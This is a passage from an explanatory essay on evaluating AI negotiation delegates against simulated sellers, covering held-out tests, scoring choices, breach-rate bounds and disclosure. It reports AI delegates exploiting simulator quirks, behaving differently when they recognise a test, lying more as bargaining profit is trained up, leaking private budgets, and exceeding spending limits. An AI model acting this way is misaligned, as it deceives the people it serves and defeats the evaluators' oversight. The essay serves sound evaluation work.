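The paper also proves a limit on how much simulator errors can distort a policy's score. For each of the opponent's turns, let ε be the largest total variation distance between the simulated and real probabilities of its replies. If outcomes are scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), the error in a policy's expected score is at most the sum of ε over the opponent's remaining turns. With five replies remaining and an ε of 0.02 for each, the error is at most 0.10, or $50 in the machine example, where outcomes span $500.

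The limit holds only if the simulator is that accurate in every situation the negotiation could reach, including those that arise only when a delegate exploits the simulator.

### Four ways to test a suspicious score

*Held-out counterparts* can expose a tactic that depends on the quirks of one simulator. Liu and colleagues trained a buyer on Amazon products, then tested it against a GPT-5.4 seller, with both the seller and the products new to the buyer.

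| Buyer | Reward with the training seller | Reward with the GPT-5.4 seller |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3 | 0.766 | 0.408 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.402 | 0.182 |
| Untrained Qwen3 | 0.013 | −0.274 |

The trained buyer lost almost half its reward when GPT-5.4 replaced the training seller, but this alone doesn't show that it had been exploiting the training seller. GPT-5.4 was a harder seller for everyone, and the GPT-5.4 buyer lost more than half its reward without having trained against either seller. The trained buyer's lead over the GPT-5.4 buyer shrank from 0.364 to 0.226. Liu and colleagues conclude that the trained buyer had learned strategies that carry over to other sellers, and its continued lead supports this, though part of its original advantage may have been specific to the training seller. The paper's main tests include no human sellers.

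Testing against held-out counterparts won't expose a tactic that exploits a weakness they share with the training simulator. In the MIT competition, hundreds of agents had different authors and instructions, but all ran on one model. If an evaluator had developed the disclosure tactic against half of them and tested it on the other half, the tactic would probably have passed. The evaluator also has to save held-out counterparts for the final test, because using them to choose between versions of the policy makes them part of the design process and brings back selection noise.

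Simulators of different kinds, such as scripts and language models, are less likely to share a weakness. Wording doesn't affect prices in TERMS-Bench, so prompt injection and repeated pleading don't work there. Conversely, a delegate that has learned to calculate a script's limit loses that advantage against a language-model seller. A large change in a delegate's score between the two kinds shows roughly where its advantage comes from, but it doesn't prove exploitation, because honest persuasion also has no effect on a script.

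*Removing the suspect tactic* measures how much of the score depends on it. The evaluator runs the delegate with and without the tactic on paired seeds. If the delegate scores $210 with the tactic and $160 without it, the tactic adds $50 in simulation. The test can't show whether the tactic would earn that $50 against real counterparts, but the owner may not need to know. If the best alternative is the soft policy at $149.20, the delegate still scores higher without the tactic.

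This test works only for tactics that someone has noticed, which is a good reason to read the highest-scoring transcripts. The test is easy to run when the tactic comes from a line in the instructions. If the model learned the tactic in training, the evaluator can block the messages that use it, but the delegate may then do badly simply because it has never had to negotiate without that tactic.

*A small human trial* is the only one of these tests that can catch a weakness common to all simulators. Testing only the suspect tactic takes far fewer people than a full comparison of policies. Suppose the tactic secures a deal in 90% of simulated negotiations, and the evaluator tries it on 20 human sellers. The chance of 14 deals or fewer is 1% if the simulator's rate holds for real sellers, but 98% if the tactic works on just half of them. At the $12.24 per person paid in the chip-trading study,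 the trial would cost about $245.

A trial of this size misses smaller errors. If the true deal rate is 80%, the chance of 14 deals or fewer is only 20%. The trial also gives little information about prices, or about sellers unlike the 20 who took part.

### When the delegate recognises the test

All four tests assume that the delegate follows the same policy in a test as in a real purchase. A language model may not, because a replay can look different from a real negotiation. The prices may be round numbers, the talks may always end after ten rounds, and the seller may answer instantly in complete sentences. If these differences change what the delegate does, it could respect the owner's limit in every replay and exceed it in real purchases.

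According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the safety report published with the model, the model sometimes remarked that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested, it misbehaved more in some cases. Suspicion can affect a model's behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it, so searching transcripts for such remarks isn't enough.

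Switching to a new simulator doesn't help if the delegate recognises that one as a test too. The evaluator can make replays harder to recognise by copying the format, delays and untidy messages of real negotiations, then compare the delegate's behaviour in replays and real purchases. Opening offers are especially useful for this comparison when the delegate moves first, because the counterpart has not yet influenced them. With the same machine and instructions, they should follow the same distribution in both settings. If they don't, something about the setting has changed the policy. But a delegate could open the same way in both and behave differently later.

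The evaluator can also check real purchases for any that exceed the delegate's limit. A review of 60 purchases has a 95% chance of including at least one violation if the delegate exceeds its limit 5% of the time, but a 45% chance if it does so 1% of the time.

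## From a replay score to a verdict on the delegate

In the machine example, the firm policy earns $168 per attempted purchase. The owner can't judge from that figure alone whether the delegate served them well. They also need to know what the alternatives would have earned. The figure depends on scoring choices that the owner may never have made, and it doesn't measure how the delegate behaved.

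### What to compare the score with

Suppose the evaluator has these averages for the same mix of sellers. All except the soft policy's are invented.

| Alternative | Average surplus | Firm policy's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Simple concession rule | $120.00 | +$48.00 |
| Soft policy | $149.20 | +$18.80 |
| The owner, in person | $185.00 | −$17.00 |
| Best policy computed for the simulator | $210.00 | −$42.00 |

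Beating a simple rule shows that the delegate is worth more than a few lines of code, but how demanding this test is depends on the rule. In Liu's benchmark, a rule that concedes 30% at each step captured 10% of the surplus that a faithful delegate could reach. Eight of the 17 models failed to beat it, and the best model captured 32%. A more careful rule-based delegate captured 70%. It shared useful evidence, asked for approval when it needed to, and escalated when the counterpart called an offer final. Liu wrote this delegate with some knowledge of how the scenarios were made, so the models were at a disadvantage.

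A competent human is a more natural standard, because without the delegate the owner would often do the bargaining. A delegate that falls short of this standard can still be useful. If bargaining takes the owner two hours, the firm policy saves that time at a cost of $17. The evaluator has to test the person and the delegate on the same cases, preferably with human sellers, because a language model may be better than a person at bargaining with another language model.

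Comparing the delegate with another available agent helps the owner choose between them, but the better one may still negotiate poorly. Comparing the delegate with the computed best policy shows how much it could improve, though only against that simulator.

Economic theory offers other standards. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares language models with an equilibrium in which rational parties agree within two rounds whenever a deal would benefit both. The comparison shows what is lost through slow bargaining, but equilibrium play may not be the best response to a seller who departs from the equilibrium. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) uses an even split of the bargaining zone as a reference point, but an owner who wants the lowest price would want more than half.

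### When the principal's wishes are vague

So far, failed talks have scored zero, as they do in many evaluations. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) also gives zero to a purchase above the buyer's limit, so a delegate that overspends scores no worse than one that correctly walks away.

Ending without a machine may in fact cost the workshop something, such as lost orders. If that cost is c, the two policies are worth:

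Firm: $168 − 0.43c

Soft: $149.20 − 0.11c

The firm policy fails to buy 43% of the time and the soft one 11%, so the soft policy is better when c exceeds $58.75. This is equivalent to the earlier break-even limit of $1,058.75, and the evaluator may find it easier to ask about a limit than about c.

The owner may have written only: "Get it as cheaply as you can, up to $1,000. I'd like one before spring." Many values of c are consistent with that. The owner may also mind a purchase at $1,100 by more than the $100 loss, because it breaks an instruction. Let b be this extra cost. The soft policy makes such purchases in 2% of its runs, so the firm policy's lead is:

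$18.80 − 0.32c + 0.02b

| Cost of having no machine (c) | Lead if b = $0 | Lead if b = $500 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | +$18.80 | +$28.80 |
| $30 | +$9.20 | +$19.20 |
| $60 | −$0.40 | +$9.60 |
| $100 | −$13.20 | −$3.20 |
| $150 | −$29.20 | −$19.20 |

The evaluator can report the verdict for every combination of b and c that fits the instructions. If b is at most $500, the firm policy is always better when c is below about $59, and the soft one is always better when c is above $90. In between, which policy is better depends on b. Because the formula is linear, checking the ends of each range is enough to find the largest and smallest lead. If the lead changes sign within the range, the evaluator should ask the owner what going without a machine would cost, since more runs can't provide that figure.

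The owner's attitude to risk may be unclear too. If the evaluator knows only that the owner prefers more surplus to less, one policy is certain to be better only if, for every level of surplus, it is at least as likely as the other to reach that level. If failed talks count as $0, the firm policy earns $200 or more in 57% of runs, against 30% for the soft one. But the soft policy earns $160 or more in 87% of runs, against 57% for the firm one, so neither is better for every owner.

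Rescoring finished runs works when only the owner's valuation changes. If the owner tells the delegate a new limit, the evaluator has to run the negotiations again. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave buyers different budgets for the same products and told them to get the lowest price they could. Buyers with large budgets gave in more readily and got smaller discounts. A delegate told it can spend $1,060 might therefore pay more even to sellers who would have accepted much less.

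### Fitting a score to people's choices

An evaluator can also try to learn what counts as a good result from people's judgements. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, did this for AgoraBench, a benchmark with nine kinds of market, including monopolies and sales by instalment. In some of them the buyer can settle for a different product. The buyer's score is:

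MERIT = 1.01 × CS + 0.88 × NP + 1.10 × AR

CS is the buyer's share of the bargaining zone. NP is the drop from the seller's opening price, divided by the gap between that price and the seller's cost. AR measures how similar the description of the product bought is to the description of the one the buyer wanted.

The weights come from a survey of 180 online workers, who each saw 20 pairs of negotiations and chose the better one in each pair from the buyer's point of view. Oh and colleagues fitted the weights to these choices using a Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two negotiations' scores into the probability that people prefer one to the other. MERIT predicted the choices with a score of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for profit alone, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

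The improvement matters most when products differ. If the buyer wants one particular machine, AR is always 1 and the other two parts fall steadily as the price rises, so MERIT ranks completed purchases from the same seller exactly as profit does. It differs from profit in how much it rewards buying at all. If the seller opens at $1,200 and has a limit of $800, a purchase at $1,000 leaves the owner no surplus but scores 1.55, while failed talks score zero. Each extra dollar of surplus adds only 0.0073, so under the formula, going without the machine is equivalent to losing about $213, far more than the $59 at which the soft policy overtakes the firm one.

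The survey gives little support for a figure like that, because the workers compared purchases with other purchases. The zero for failed talks is an assumption, which Oh and colleagues describe as standard in economics. It affects their own results, such as these for GPT-5.1 as the buyer of a single product:

| How the buyer bargains | Deals closed | Profit per attempt | MERIT |
|---|---|---|---|
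| Reasons before each move | 99.6% | $22.50 | 1.849 |
| Follows a fixed price schedule | 50.4% | $25.10 | 1.423 |
| Knows the MERIT formula | 99.1% | $30.70 | 2.027 |

The fixed schedule earns more than reasoning before each move but has a much lower MERIT score. If we subtract the cost of going without the product for each failed negotiation, as in the machine example, reasoning comes out ahead once that cost exceeds about $5. Many buyers would probably accept MERIT's ranking here, but a dealer looking for bargains might not.

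The buyer in the last row was told the formula that would later be used to score it, so its high MERIT is no surprise. Its higher profit is better evidence that it bargained well. Weights fitted to a crowd can serve as a default, but they shouldn't override a preference the owner has expressed.

### Conduct that an average hides

A delegate can earn a good average score while exceeding its limit, revealing secrets or lying. Of the agreements in Liu's tests that breached a duty to the principal, 29% still gave the principal a positive surplus. When the principal tightened the limit partway through, 13% of the agreements reached afterwards met the old limit but not the new one.

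Such conduct needs to be counted separately because its effect on the score depends on the simulator. If Liu's scripted counterpart learns a limit, it offers exactly that amount and refuses to improve on it. One sentence disclosing the limit reduced the careful rule-based delegate's surplus from 70% to zero.

Language models may settle for less as sellers when they know the buyer's limit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had five models bargain with copies of themselves over cheap groceries. When neither side knew the other's limit, buyers took between 40% and 53% of the bargaining zone, depending on the model. When the seller knew the buyer's limit, buyers took between 58% and 70%, and their share rose in all five models. The informed sellers made softer opening offers and conceded more. They learned the limit from their instructions, not from the buyer, but the result suggests that a replay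 against such sellers could reward a delegate for disclosing its limit, even though a human seller might then hold out for the whole bargaining zone.

Telling a model what to keep private may not stop it from disclosing that information. In *MAGPIE* (2025), GPT-4 leaked 61.4% of its private information when it had to work out what was sensitive, and 56.0% when its instructions specified this. Counting disclosures in messages misses what the offers reveal. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) shows that a counterpart can infer a budget from the pattern of offers even when cryptography hides the budget itself. Adding randomness to the offers made these inferences 43–50% less accurate.

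A delegate may lie more as it gets better at bargaining. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model to maximise its bargaining profit, it got better deals but became less honest. They measured honesty with a language-model judge on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4. A second judge ranked the experiments in almost the same order but gave different scores, so an evaluator should use the same judge for every delegate and not treat its scores as exact.

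The safer way to handle breaches is to set a maximum rate for each kind and compare earnings only among the delegates that stay below it. If the evaluator instead deducts a penalty for each breach, as with b above, enough profit makes up for any number of breaches, and agency law doesn't treat human delegates that way. In the price negotiations of Zhang and colleagues, GLM-5.1 came closest to the computed best policy but committed serious violations, such as invalid actions or offers beyond its limit, in 24 of 1,800 negotiations. Claude Opus 4.6 was almost as close and committed none.

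Software can prevent some breaches. Liu added a check that blocked one model's unauthorised commitments. This removed nearly all unauthorised agreements but did not prevent disclosure. In the machine example, a check that refuses any price above $1,000 would raise the soft policy's average from $149.20 to $151.20 and remove its worst fault.

### How many clean runs are enough

If a delegate commits a breach in a share r of negotiations, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. If there are no breaches in 300 runs, any rate above about 1% is implausible, because it would have produced at least one breach with at least 95% probability. This upper bound is approximately 3/n.

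| Highest acceptable rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A single breach raises the number of runs needed for a 1% bound from 299 to 473. If the developer fixes the fault instead, the policy is new and the count starts again.

The bound also depends on which counterparts the delegate met. The soft policy exceeds the limit only with sellers who need $1,100, and 300 ordinary runs include about 30 of them. If the delegate never breaches the limit in those 30 runs, the upper bound on its breach rate with such sellers is still almost 10%. Running all 300 negotiations with these sellers, again without a breach, would lower that bound to 1%. If these sellers make up a tenth of the market and breaches happen only with them, the overall bound would be 0.1%.

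The acceptable rate also depends on scale. A workshop that buys one machine a year may accept a bound of 1%. For a company whose delegate makes 100,000 purchases a year, the same bound allows up to 1,000 breaches a year.

### One deal or the average

The owner might object that they wanted one machine, and that if the firm delegate returns without one, its average over 500 simulated purchases is no consolation. The usual reply is that the delegate controlled only its policy, not the choice of seller or the seller's deadline, so judging it by the result means praising or blaming it for luck.

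The reply is right about how to decide whether to use the delegate again, but the objection contains a fair point about risk. Someone who buys once may reasonably choose a policy with a lower average and fewer failures. An evaluator can account for that preference by including the cost of going without a machine or by reporting the worst outcomes. Both methods still require many runs.

The single deal is also evidence, though weak. Suppose the owner thinks the firm delegate's closing rate on real purchases is equally likely to be 57%, as in the replay, or only 30%. One failure to close raises the probability of the lower rate from 50% to 62%. Four failures in a row raise it to 88%, enough that the owner should doubt the simulator.

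The owner's own impression adds little. In Anthropic's Project Deal, people with the weaker model got worse prices and didn't seem to notice.

A middle course is to judge the delegate's conduct in the one negotiation. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) compares each of a delegate's moves with what a fixed "reasonable agent" would have done, such as gathering information first and opening with a favourable offer. A good result from a careless process then counts as lucky. When the models acted as buyers, GPT-4.1 was careless and got a poor result in 95% of tasks. Three newer models were diligent but still got poor results in roughly 90%. The seller was always Gemini 3 Flash, which may have been a hard counterpart. But if diligence improves results so little, a process score can't replace an estimate of what the policy earns. It is more useful for finding negligence, which an owner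 can fairly complain about after a single deal.

The reply is weakest when the real seller was unlike all the simulated ones. Suppose some sellers take offence at a low opening offer and stop answering. The firm policy earns nothing from them, the soft policy earns $140, and the simulator has no such sellers. If the owner's purchase fails this way, the evaluator can't dismiss it as bad luck, because the replay never estimated how often it would happen. If offended sellers make up a share s of the market and the rest keep their original mix, the firm policy's lead is:

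$18.80 × (1 − s) − $140s

This is negative once s exceeds about 12%. The evaluator can't estimate the share from one offended seller, but can conclude that the population was incomplete. The evaluator should add the new type, report the scores over a range of shares, and withdraw the original verdict if the ranking changes within that range. If such sellers are common in the trade, the firm policy was a poor choice and the replay overrated it.

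The owner also shares responsibility for the policy because the owner wrote the instructions. If those instructions include too little about what the owner wants, as in Anthropic's Project Swap, a bad result isn't entirely due to the bargaining.

### What an evaluation should disclose

Other people can check a verdict only if they know how the evaluator reached it.

| Disclosure | Why a reader needs it |
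|---|---|
| Model version, instructions, tools, memory and sampling settings | The score applies only to this exact policy |
| How each simulated counterpart works | Readers can see which real counterparts are missing |
| The share of each type, and the results for each | Readers can recalculate the score for their own market |
| Seeds, number of runs and number of versions tried | Others can repeat the test and allow for selection noise |
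| How failed talks and breaches count | Readers can apply their own preferences |
| Any comparison with people, or a statement that there was none | The simulator gap may be larger than the reported differences |
| Who built and paid for the simulator | Readers can look for choices that favour the builder |

Liu's paper is a good model of disclosure. It says that there was no study with human counterparts, and that fixed seeds don't make the models' outputs exactly repeatable. It also admits to changing three scoring rules after some test results were in. All three changes could only lower the reported number of breaches, so readers would have good reason to be suspicious if the paper didn't also report how much the changes mattered. Under the original rules, each model's rate of faithful success would have been at most 5.9 percentage points lower, and the ranking would have been almost the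 same.

The builder's interest matters because many defensible choices in a simulator decide the result. A company selling the firm policy could assume that 30% of sellers are urgent, and a competitor selling the soft one could assume 10%. Each company's policy would win its own test without either company falsifying anything. Anthropic built both of its marketplaces and sells the models that traded in them. A buyer should know this, though it is not evidence of bias. A seller of delegates can make its results more credible by fixing the population and scoring rules before the runs, and by letting someone with no stake in the sale choose the held-out counterparts.
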